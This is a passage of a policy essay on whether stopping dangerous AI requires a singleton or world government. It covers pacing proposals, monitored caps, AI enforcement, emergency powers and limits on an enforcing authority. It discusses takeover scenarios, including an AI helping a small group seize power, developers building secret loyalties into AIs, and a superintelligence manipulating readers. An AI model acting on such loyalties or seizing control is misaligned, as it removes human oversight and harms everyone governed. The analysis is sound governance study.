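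In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Amodei rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones. The proposed law would require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

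Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. After the September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the promise absurdly small. He compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85 when he needed to stop.

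A rough calculation supports Häggström's complaint about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough to matter. But that delay is longer than America's lead over China, so American companies could lose the lead if the law bound only them. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on export controls that slow China down or on an agreement with it.

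The American and Chinese governments had at least begun to talk about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control.

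These contacts belong to the first two stages of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch. The hotline might keep an accident from turning into a crisis, and it gives officials some practice dealing with each other. The third stage would begin with a limit on training, and neither government announced one.

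## Testing whether a workable act requires a singleton

The hotline and the draft agreement both leave the United States and China as independent states that can refuse each other's demands. Some writers doubt that anything of this kind could hold back dangerous AI for long. In their view, whoever can stop every AI project on Earth already rules the Earth. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A workable act must stop everyone from building a catastrophic AI until safe methods exist.
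2. Stopping everyone takes the power to detect and stop AI projects even in the strongest states.
3. An agency with that power is supreme and controls major features of the world.
4. Therefore a workable act creates a singleton.

If this is right, anyone who rejects every singleton must also reject every pivotal act that would work.

### Where the argument comes from

The bluntest claim that a workable act requires a singleton comes from the discussion under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. The participant who asked what a team should do after melting the world's GPUs concluded that any pivotal act worthy of the name would essentially turn the team into a world government powered by AI. The participant argued that if this weren't necessary, somebody should be able to describe one realistic act that avoids it, and said they had never heard of one. The challenge is fair, but one person not having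 heard of such an act is weak evidence that none exists.

Mayer, who argues that preventing misaligned AI requires a lot of control over the world, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks people who prefer regulation overlook that effective regulation needs a powerful entity too. Every pivotal act he knows of eventually leads to some powerful controlling structure, but he doesn't think one person or organisation has to run it. He says he had assumed that a pivotal act must put somebody directly in power until writing his essay changed his mind.

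A 2025 proposal on an online forum criticises "burn all GPUs" for focusing too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. If an AI destroyed the chips without explaining why, people would rebel, and the AI would have to suppress them permanently. An AI that can suppress everyone has many ways to prevent a rival, so the chips hardly matter. The proposal's preferred alternative is an aligned superintelligence that shows what it can do, harms nobody, explains the danger and switches itself off. People could then decide whether to regulate AI.

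This proposal accepts that the argument holds for acts imposed by force, and tries to avoid it by leaving the decision to others. But if most states chose regulation, they would still have to enforce it on the rest. Governments that had just watched an AI demonstrate such power might also want one of their own. One reply to a similar idea put that idea's chance of success at probably less than 10 percent.

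Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research nonprofit, describes how a world government could emerge without anyone planning a pivotal act. If the first project to build an AI as capable as people at most things also manages to align it, somebody must decide what the AI should do when its written principles are unclear. The obvious candidate is the project's board. If the AI then quickly becomes a superintelligence, the board might be able to automate 99 percent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Others would regain power only if the board chose to give it back.

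Forethought treats this as one possibility among several. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outsiders such as chip suppliers. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and take it over. If a government runs the project, other states might threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts unless they get a copy of the AI. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain.

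This makes a strong case that AI enforcement would create a singleton, since that test case assumes an AI far ahead of all others. It also suggests that a singleton might form even without a pivotal act. Scher and colleagues expect that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that some kind of singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into states and international alliances. Someone who opposes a pivotal act because it would create a singleton should therefore ask how likely one is without the act, and who would control it.

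### Three meanings of "singleton"

The conclusion is much more alarming on some readings of "singleton" than on others. Bostrom uses the word very broadly, to include a moral code that people enforce on each other and a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures come to share basically the same values. In that world, the single "agency" would be the shared values together with everyone who holds them, and nobody would be giving orders.

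On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, a singleton is an agency that can both defeat any rival and control matters such as taxes and territory. A world government, the more familiar idea, makes laws for everyone and has officials, courts and police to apply them.

Proof that a workable act needs worldwide coordination would show, at most, that it needs a singleton in the broad sense. It would not show that the act needs a world government with powers such as taxation. The argument is easiest to prove in the broad sense, but people mostly fear a world government, so it is important not to switch between the two senses.

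### Who has to be stopped

A workable act must stop everyone who could build a catastrophic AI, but that group excludes most people. MIRI argues that a halt could succeed without every country's participation. A coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. Most countries have no advanced chip industry, so the coalition could deny them equipment without governing them.

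This approach makes the task smaller but leaves the hardest part, because the states most able to build a dangerous AI are also among the best armed. It also works only while AI needs scarce chips.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that protecting civilisation from dangerous technologies would require two abilities the world lacks: states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states. His argument supports the case for a singleton, but it covers every technology that might prove devastating. An act against AI alone would need to solve one coordination problem between states, and would need much better policing of individuals only if small projects became dangerous.

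### Rivals who can stop each other

A workable act requires that every state can be stopped by somebody. The argument concludes that a single agency must be able to stop them all, but this doesn't follow, because different actors could stop different states. Suppose the United States can stop any project in China, China can stop any project in the United States, and either can stop a project anywhere else. Then every project can be stopped, but no state is supreme.

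The mutual threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would work this way. So would Critch's plan in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* to divide an AI immune system among many institutions, as long as no institution controlled all of it.

Critics can reply that such a balance won't last. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that threats can't prevent superintelligence because some powerful people want it too much to be deterred, so others must make it impossible for them to build it. Even if threats work at first, one side may move its projects beyond the other's reach. If the chance of this is 5 percent each year, the balance has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. The side that escaped might then build a superintelligence and become a singleton.

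Nuclear deterrence has lasted much longer than 20 years without a world government, but it has only had to keep states from using their bombs against each other. Deterrence in AI would have to keep superpowers from building something they want, which is harder. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a good counterexample to the argument's logic but a doubtful example of a workable act.

MIRI proposes that rival powers form a military coalition against a common danger without merging into one state, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. Chinese Nationalists and Communists similarly suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI thinks the United States and China could cooperate in the same way if they took superintelligence as seriously as those allies took their enemies.

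These examples are better evidence that rivals can form a coalition than that they can maintain one. MIRI lists seven, of which six lasted between two and six years. The alliance between the Chinese parties lasted longest, about ten years, and then they went back to fighting each other. A halt on AI might have to last for decades. Allies facing an invading army also see every day why they need each other, while members of a successful halt would see less and less evidence of the danger, so after 20 quiet years a new leader might reasonably wonder whether it was ever real.

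### Inspection and the right to leave

Under the monitored cap, rivals would inspect each other's data centres, so they would not have to rely on threats alone. Scher and colleagues say they centralised only the functions that had to be central, such as maintaining the limits on AI. States would keep their own intelligence services and do much of the verification and enforcement themselves. The United States and China could each veto the Council's decisions, so neither would have a legal superior.

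Smaller states would have no veto, so the coalition would have supreme authority over AI in most of the world, but not in the two states most able to build a superintelligence.

The right to leave also suggests that the cap isn't a singleton, since a singleton could stop its members from leaving. But a state that left would have to give up its large clusters and could still face attack. One critic of the draft asked why any superpower would permanently hand its power to another body. The reply was that staying out would also be unattractive, since outsiders would get no AI chips or would risk having their projects disrupted. This is probably true of a small state, but the United States or China could refuse to hand over its chips and defend them with nuclear weapons. The cap isn't a singleton because they could do this, but such a refusal is also the most likely way for the cap to fail.

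In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft) thinks such an arrangement would eventually break down. He argues that a long enough pause would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join. Otherwise any country could leave, develop AI and perhaps become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though countries gain much less from being tax havens than they would from leaving a pause.

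He also expects enforcement to become more intrusive as AI gets cheaper. Based on one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023 and is exactly the upper limit in the draft agreement. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made computing 11 times as expensive, continued progress would bring the price back down in seven to ten years. Stopping that progress might require a worldwide police force that suppressed what people now regard as free speech.

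Tax havens are an imperfect comparison because they cost other governments money, whereas a superintelligence built in a haven might kill their citizens. Governments that believed in this danger would go much further to close such a haven, but those that didn't would consider only the wealth superintelligence could bring.

Matthew Barnett also mentions long-lasting bans that needed no world government, including those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests. States agreed to the test ban in 1963, but France and China never signed it. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The treaty still succeeded, because the other nuclear powers moved their tests underground. A ban on superintelligence would probably fail completely if two major powers ignored it for more than a decade.

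Whether a pause requires a singleton depends heavily on how long the pause must last. Matthew Barnett suggests that a global police state may be the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he is uncertain even about that. His argument has much less force against a shorter pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a plan for a shorter pause by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. They spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the power of AI widely, while keeping the process reversible. If ten years or so is enough, the two countries might manage the pause as equals.

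*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. It refers readers to Matthew Barnett's essay for more on this risk, so the two essays are not independent support for the claim. A commenter in the same debate replied that people and states would almost certainly rather end a pause than accept totalitarianism. If so, a pause is less dangerous than its critics fear but also less likely to work. A long pause might require a singleton, and it would end if people refused to create one.

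### Persuading every developer

Mayer's best example of control without a controller is an article that would keep its readers from accidentally building a misaligned AI. Its author would need only an internet connection, and the controlling structure would be spread across the readers' brains.

Mayer told a commenter that this would be a pivotal act if the article's contents reached everyone who might build such an AI by accident, now or in the future, and if none of them wanted to build one on purpose. He added that it might work even if some of them did want to, because the article's readers might push for effective regulation. That would again raise the question of who enforces the regulation.

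The first condition is very demanding. Suppose the article has a 99.99 percent chance of convincing each of the 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences. About seven would remain unconvinced, and the chance of convincing them all would be only 0.1 percent. The article could still work today, because seven scattered people couldn't build a leading model, which takes hundreds of staff and a great many chips. But that would become less of an obstacle as AI got cheaper to build.

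Critics could also question whether such an article leaves its readers free. If it persuades them because it is true and they can check it, they have learned something. But if a superintelligence wrote it so skilfully that nobody could resist, the superintelligence would be controlling its readers, and their agreement would mean little. Bostrom lists mind control among the technologies that might make a singleton permanent. Honest persuasion is an alternative to a central authority, but an honest article is unlikely to be as reliable as Mayer's example requires.

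### Solving the technical problem

Another way to avoid a singleton is to make policing unnecessary. If researchers found a cheap and reliable method of alignment, developers would have a strong reason to use it, since an AI that turns on its makers is useless to them. The world might then be safe with many competing developers and no central authority.

In Mayer's other main example, he can upload himself, run a million times faster than normal, copy himself and edit his own brain. He could then probably take enough control of the world to remove every existential risk, or he could solve alignment instead. He counts the upload itself as a pivotal act because it would very probably lead to a safe world, but he expects either himself or an aligned AI to have a great deal of control over that world. He says he would really trust fewer than ten people with such an upload.

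He gives little reason why solving alignment must end in central control. He could publish the solution for everyone to use. But some developers might be careless, and others might deliberately build an AI to do harm. Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may act first. For instance, AI may learn to break into power grids and hospitals before anyone has used it to repair their software.

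*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical American company that solves alignment in the 2030s and builds a superhuman AI. The AI still has to set up global monitoring so that nobody builds a misaligned one, which takes time, trust and political support. The scenario shows why solving alignment once might not be enough. The paper concludes that some international regime "seems inevitable" if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe.

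However, the regime could be fairly modest. If many countries had aligned AIs strong enough to contain an occasional rogue, they could deal with dangerous projects much as they deal with organised crime. They would need a singleton only if one missed project could still defeat all of them. The other limitation is that a pivotal act is supposed to protect the world while researchers look for a solution, so the hope of finding one doesn't settle who should protect it in the meantime.

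### An authority that controls only AI

A supreme authority might be less worrying if it controlled only AI and had no say over taxes, borders or governments. Such an authority wouldn't be a singleton on the strict reading of the term.

The obvious objection to an authority limited to AI is that it might have to close a data centre guarded by the American army. If it could win that fight, it could probably also win one over taxes, whatever its charter allowed. It would then probably count as a singleton, because Bostrom defines a singleton by what it is able to do and includes a machine that only enforces a few background conditions. If the authority couldn't win, it would depend on American consent and wouldn't be supreme even over AI.

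Some arrangements could fall between these two cases, because power over chips can be useless for other purposes. Scher and colleagues mention, but leave out of their draft, a system in which new chips would keep working only while several parties renewed their licences. A party that refused could gradually shut down a superpower's AI without being able to defeat its army. But the superpower might break the locks, build chips without them or threaten whoever controlled the licences. The authority would need protection from states, which could withdraw it.

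Governments once considered an authority of this kind for nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own or manage all atomic work that might lead to a bomb, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, in part because it didn't want to lose its veto or let the United States keep its bombs in the meantime. Although the authority would have covered only one technology, the Soviet government saw it as a threat to its independence. Scher and colleagues avoid this objection by letting both superpowers keep a veto, but this also means nobody can compel either of them.

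Control over AI would also become more valuable as AI did more of the world's work. Switching off every AI chip today would cause a severe recession, but most people could still do their jobs. If AI did 99 percent of the work, as in Forethought's scenario, control over who could use it would be worth at least as much as the power to tax. A low cap on training partly avoids this by keeping AI less capable, but AI enforcement doesn't, because it would let safe AI spread through the whole economy while one system determined what counted as safe.

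A task AI makes it harder to say what an authority is "able" to do. Suppose its makers design it only to stop dangerous projects, and nobody can ever change its instructions. It would be powerful enough to collect taxes but never would. Whether it counts as a singleton is mostly a matter of definition, and is much less important than whether its instructions really are fixed. Operators who could change them would have general power over the world, but making the instructions permanent would prevent anyone from correcting a mistake.

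### The acts against the three readings

The table applies the three readings to the test cases, and to uploading and persuasion. It assumes that each act works as its supporters intend.

| | Singleton in the broad sense | Bostrom's two powers, taken strictly | Ordinary world government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware destruction | Yes, because one attacker decides for everyone who may have AI chips | Probably, because an attacker who can keep every state from rebuilding could also dictate taxes and borders | Not necessarily, because states could keep their own laws, though the attacker might take over some of them to keep factories closed |
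| Monitored cap | Borderline, because nearly all states follow common rules, but only on AI | No, because the United States and China can each block decisions, and the coalition has no control over taxes or borders | No, because members keep their own governments, courts and armies |
| AI enforcement | Yes, because one AI has the final say over all AI development | Almost certainly, because an AI that can overrule every state could protect itself and enforce other orders | Not necessarily, because the AI might do nothing else, though its operators could use it to govern |
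| Uploading researchers | No, because the copies only do research at first | No, unless they use their discoveries to take control | No, because they make no laws for anyone else |
| Persuasion | Borderline, because every developer shares an important aim but perhaps nothing else | No, because nobody can stop a developer who has a change of heart | No, because there are no officials and nobody gives orders |

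The cap is a borderline case on the broad reading because Bostrom says a moral code must coordinate behaviour across world society to count as a singleton, and a code about AI training covers only a small part of that behaviour. Persuasion falls short for the same reason. It would come closer if convinced developers also refused to work with, or sell chips to, anyone who took risks, since holdouts would then have a selfish reason to join.

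Hardware destruction and AI enforcement come closest to the strict reading because both must overcome states that never agreed to them. The attacker or the AI has to be stronger than any state that resists, and that strength could be used for much more than stopping AI. An authority that states consent to needs less strength, but its strongest members can leave. The argument for a singleton is therefore convincing for acts imposed on the superpowers, but for an agreement between them it is convincing only if the agreement has to outlast their willingness to keep it.

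### Whether a temporary monopoly counts

According to Arbital, an AI would hopefully have to prevent hostile superintelligences only for a limited time. Such an AI could still be a singleton, because Bostrom sets no minimum time that a singleton must last. He writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" once it forms, so his definition can't require permanence.

Who can end the arrangement matters more. An AI might stop all its rivals for ten years and then shut down. If its operators could have kept it running but chose not to, they were a singleton that gave up power. If other states could have switched it off in the third year, neither the operators nor the AI was ever supreme. If the AI's design fixed the shutdown date and nobody could change it, the world had a singleton for those ten years.

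A monopoly on a powerful technology doesn't by itself make its holder a singleton. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it wasn't a singleton. It had few bombs at first, knew little about Soviet progress and didn't use force to keep the Soviet Union from building its own. A successful pivotal act would give someone much more power than the United States had then, since it would have to stop others from building dangerous AI, and the United States failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

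A temporary monopoly may also lead to a permanent one. The act is meant to end when people can build superintelligence safely, but whoever then builds the first one might gain the power that Forethought describes. A singleton could therefore form within months of the ban ending, even if the world had avoided one during decades of prevention.

### Why a world government is only a borderline case

Arbital lists a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of a pivotal act. This is consistent with the claim that a pivotal act needs a singleton, because a singleton could be necessary for preventing a catastrophe without being sufficient.

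Arbital's other borderline example is a widely used gene therapy that would raise anyone's IQ to at least 120. By contrast, its list of potential pivotal acts includes enhancement that would make the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone without it. A world government or a smarter population would help humanity deal with AI, but neither would guarantee that humanity dealt with it well.

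Arbital's deck-of-cards analogy shows what else a world government would have to do. If it stopped the deal while researchers turned most of the black aces red, it would carry out a pivotal act. If it stopped the deal for ten years and then resumed with the same cards, it would gain ten years but leave the odds unchanged. If it never allowed another deal, it would resemble the joker that keeps every ace from appearing.

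A world government could also build dangerous AI itself. It would have no rivals to race against, but its leaders might still be impatient, or wrongly believe that their researchers had solved alignment. No other state would be strong enough to sabotage a project it considered reckless, as one might in a divided world.

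## Limiting the power of the enforcing authority

An authority that succeeded in keeping everyone from building a catastrophic AI could still govern badly for a very long time, because whatever made it strong enough to stop dangerous projects would also make it hard to remove.

### Failure without rivals

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but he warns that if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade it, its people may leave, and foreign inventions may reach it. More successful countries also give reformers a model to copy. None of this can help people living under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, similarly argues in its *cosmopolitan case against world government* that people harmed by a world government's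 policies could not "vote with their feet".

An authority that controlled only AI would leave most of these protections in place, since people could still move between countries with different taxes and laws. But its AI rules would apply in every country. If the authority banned a harmless medical AI by mistake, no country could show the mistake by allowing the AI and curing more patients.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself. This variety would help against honest mistakes, but a singleton that turned bad could abolish it.

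Critics of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* think Bostrom underrates the danger from states. A state that can prevent a disaster may not bother to. Economists have long regarded farm subsidies as wasteful, for example, yet nearly every country pays them because a small, well-organised group benefits. A government that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping a single pandemic, and might even start one to keep its position. Bostrom's defenders reply that he describes what prevention would require if a technology let almost anyone kill millions, and that he discusses the risk of despotism himself. They describe his claims accurately, but anyone who wants to build a system of mass surveillance still has to estimate how likely its rulers are to use it to prevent disasters.

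### Caplan's argument about world government

The economist Bryan Caplan regards lasting tyranny as a global catastrophe in its own right. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which killed over 100 million civilians, didn't last longer. Nazi Germany fell after less than 13 years because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions starved. Conditions improved because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

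Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea has, but then it learns little and falls behind, and its neighbours may eventually be able to remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world state would avoid both problems, because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

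Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if the number falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world government at most a one-in-five chance of forming.

He admits the numbers involve guesswork, but the gap between 0.1 and 25 percent shows how important he thinks the existence of other countries is. The figures also suggest that a shorter-lived world authority would be less risky. If the 25 percent were spread evenly over a thousand years, an authority that lasted only 20 years would carry a risk of about 0.6 percent. The actual risk would probably be higher, since a new authority has weak traditions and an ambitious leader may try to take it over early.

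Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was that it might later become totalitarian. He thought it highly implausible that a country could take over the world through a breakthrough in AI, because modern communications would let others catch up too soon. This looks less convincing now, because if AI improved very quickly, even a six-month lead might be enough to take over.

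He also thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger to the world. Much of the case for stopping AI fits this description. He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, but adds that people have often exaggerated such dangers.

He also argues that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An authority that punished dissent might likewise silence a researcher who discovered that its approved alignment method didn't work, and so allow the kind of disaster it was given power to prevent.

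### Rulers who need fewer people

Every dictator so far has needed other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, hard-line Communists tried to seize power from Gorbachev and failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

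They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could staff the army and the civil service with AIs loyal only to that leader. A developer could secretly build loyalty to itself into AIs that other people use, for instance in weapons. Or a few people could keep for themselves the AIs best at strategy, hacking and weapons design. AI enforcement would give its operators this last advantage from the start, and a hidden loyalty could corrupt an AI that inspects data centres as easily as one that controls weapons.

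A plot is more likely to be exposed when it needs more people. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent. If AIs do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

Loyal AIs could also solve the problem of succession. Caplan expected better surveillance alone to add little to a regime's lifespan, because the real threat came from secret doubters within the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could detect these doubters, genetic selection for obedience, and treatments that would keep a dictator alive indefinitely. An AI could replace the party. It wouldn't age or envy people abroad, and it could keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. This could cause lock-in, a situation that nobody can change from inside or outside. Caplan's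 estimates are from 2008 and give AI little weight, so they may be too low.

The same technology could make coups harder if its makers designed it to refuse illegal orders, because such an AI would be more dependable than a frightened conscript. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AIs not to help with coups and to let outsiders test them for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to share access to the most capable systems.

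### Which future to compare with

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse their agreement, because it would centralise AI computing, monitor training and track researchers. They mainly reply that the present course is far more dangerous, since it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also note that the American government already has similar powers, such as those over nuclear research. A halt would at least give people time to design better institutions.

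Caplan compares a world government with a world of many independent countries, whereas Scher and colleagues compare a limited authority with a race that one company may win. Each comparison may be right given the alternative it assumes, so the dispute depends largely on what would happen if nobody set up the authority.

Let s be the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in the coming decades, a the chance that it obeys its makers, and k the chance that a small group then keeps power permanently. Without the authority, the chance that a small group keeps power permanently is s × a × k, and the chance that a superintelligence escapes everyone's control is s × (1 − a). The table shows four illustrative views.

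| View | s | a | k | Lasting rule by a few | AI beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is unlikely | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Likely, and alignment is very hard | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Likely and easy to align, with one winner | 90% | 90% | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Likely and easy to align, with many competitors | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4% | 9% |

Suppose that the authority would remove both dangers but had a 5 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and that the tyranny and the two dangers would be equally bad. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely would expect almost no benefit from the authority, while people holding any of the other views would favour it. If the chance of tyranny were 25 percent, Caplan's figure for a single world government, only people holding the second or third view would still favour it.

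The second view is closest to MIRI's. On that view, the few people in charge would most likely lose control of the superintelligence and die with everyone else, so the case for a halt depends on the risk of extinction and the warning about one to ten people matters little. The warning should be much more worrying to people who are optimistic about alignment, at least if they expect one project to win.

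Comparing a halt with an unchecked race also makes the halt look better, because it leaves out milder policies. Forethought expects a government to step in if a private project gets close to such power, which would put more people in charge, though perhaps not many more. A halt may also only postpone the danger. If a company builds superintelligence the year after the halt ends, one to ten people could still end up in control unless somebody has used the halt to prevent it.

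### How governments use emergency powers

An authority set up to stop dangerous AI would resemble a government in a state of emergency. It would have unusual powers to deal with a serious threat and would promise to give them up later. There is good evidence on how governments behave in this position because states of emergency are common. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine in ten constitutions provide for them and that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019.

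Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or continued it past the legal limit. Most governments therefore obeyed the rules, at least formally. But an authority over AI might use emergency powers many times. If each use had a 13 percent chance of being unlawful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten uses would be unlawful is about 75 percent.

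Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies in that study. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the Covid-19 pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. This may be because governments with stricter rules have more rules to break. Whatever the reason, a coalition of democracies might break its charter during a scare about AI.

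Emergencies also tend to accompany democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raised the figure to 75 percent. If 4 percent of democracies eroded in a year without an emergency, 6 or 7 percent would erode in a year with one. Some of the difference may be because countries already in trouble declare more emergencies.

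Emergency powers can also outlast their purpose. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, at first for 12 days. Parliament kept extending it for nearly two years, then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. Egypt's emergency began in 1981 and lasted until 2012. In the United States, a national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, but presidents have renewed the one declared during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 every year since.

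Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries take longer to return to normal when a state of emergency gives the executive more additional power. That is a bad sign for any act that would give its operators power over the whole world. Even a temporary state of emergency can have permanent effects. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdogan of Turkey used a state of emergency to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and to change the constitution in favour of the presidency.

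National governments also have neighbours, foreign creditors and usually some independent courts. A global authority might have none of these, so its record could be worse.

### Limits in the authority's charter

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, control by several states and transparency to prevent abuse. A narrow mandate would make abuses easier to recognise, but the authority might find reasons to widen it. Caplan gives the example of a global environmental agency. Environmental policy affects so much of the economy that an agency able to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI authority could similarly claim to need power over electricity, universities and encrypted messages. A charter could rule out such powers in advance, but someone independent of the authority would have to enforce it.

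Expiry dates would force members to reconsider the authority. Forethought proposes that the first project to build human-level AI should have interim rules that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. Governments took a similar approach with the satellite organisation Intelsat, which they founded under interim rules in 1964 and gave permanent ones in 1973. But the board of a superintelligence project might be able to ignore its expiry date and use the AI to stay in power, which Intelsat's leaders could not do with satellites.

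An expiry date can also end the ban on dangerous AI before anyone has solved alignment. One solution is to let the governing arrangement expire while the ban continues. The charter must then specify what happens if the members can't agree on a replacement. If the old arrangement continues by default, whoever benefits from it can block the talks, and if it lapses, a state that wants to escape the ban can block them. The blog post *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions cover how emergencies begin far more thoroughly than how they end, and the founders of an AI authority could easily make the same mistake.

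Vetoes let one government stop another from misusing the authority. If each member had a 20 percent chance of becoming authoritarian within 20 years, independently of the others, the chance that both members of a two-state council would become authoritarian is 4 percent. For all five members of a five-state council, it is 0.03 percent. But countries influence each other, and China, one of the two founding members in the draft agreement, is already a one-party state. The vetoes in that agreement also protect the United States and China from each other much better than they protect anyone else.

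Forethought would admit only democracies to its project. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of government by the army or a strong leader, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. A coalition of democracies could not run the monitored cap, which needs China's participation. More vetoes could tempt leaders to bypass the process. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, though this correlation doesn't prove that the requirement caused the violations.

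Forethought notes that advanced AI could allow very rapid population growth, including in digital citizens, so under one person, one vote a country could seize control by growing its population fastest. Ordinary federations don't have this problem. Giving each country one vote would also be unfair, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore prefers voting shares that reflect each country's size at the start and then stay fixed.

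Fixed voting shares may become very disproportionate to population. If two countries start with equal populations and one grows 2 percent a year faster, it will have 2.7 times as many people after 50 years but the same number of votes. The United Nations Security Council has a similar problem, because Britain and France have had vetoes since 1945 and India has none. A scheduled review could correct the shares, but the countries about to lose votes would have to accept it.

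States outside the authority need assurances, because fear of a coming world government could drive them to steal AI models, cut corners on safety or attack. Forethought recommends giving these states major benefits from AI and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Promises alone are weak protection. In 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. These states would be safer if they kept something the authority needed, such as part of the chip supply chain.

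Published rules help outsiders notice when the authority breaks them. If an AI enforces the rules, people also need to know whether its training has made it follow those rules or made it secretly loyal to someone. Rules can't settle every case, so the charter must say who interprets them and how others can challenge the interpretation.

### A night-watchman AI

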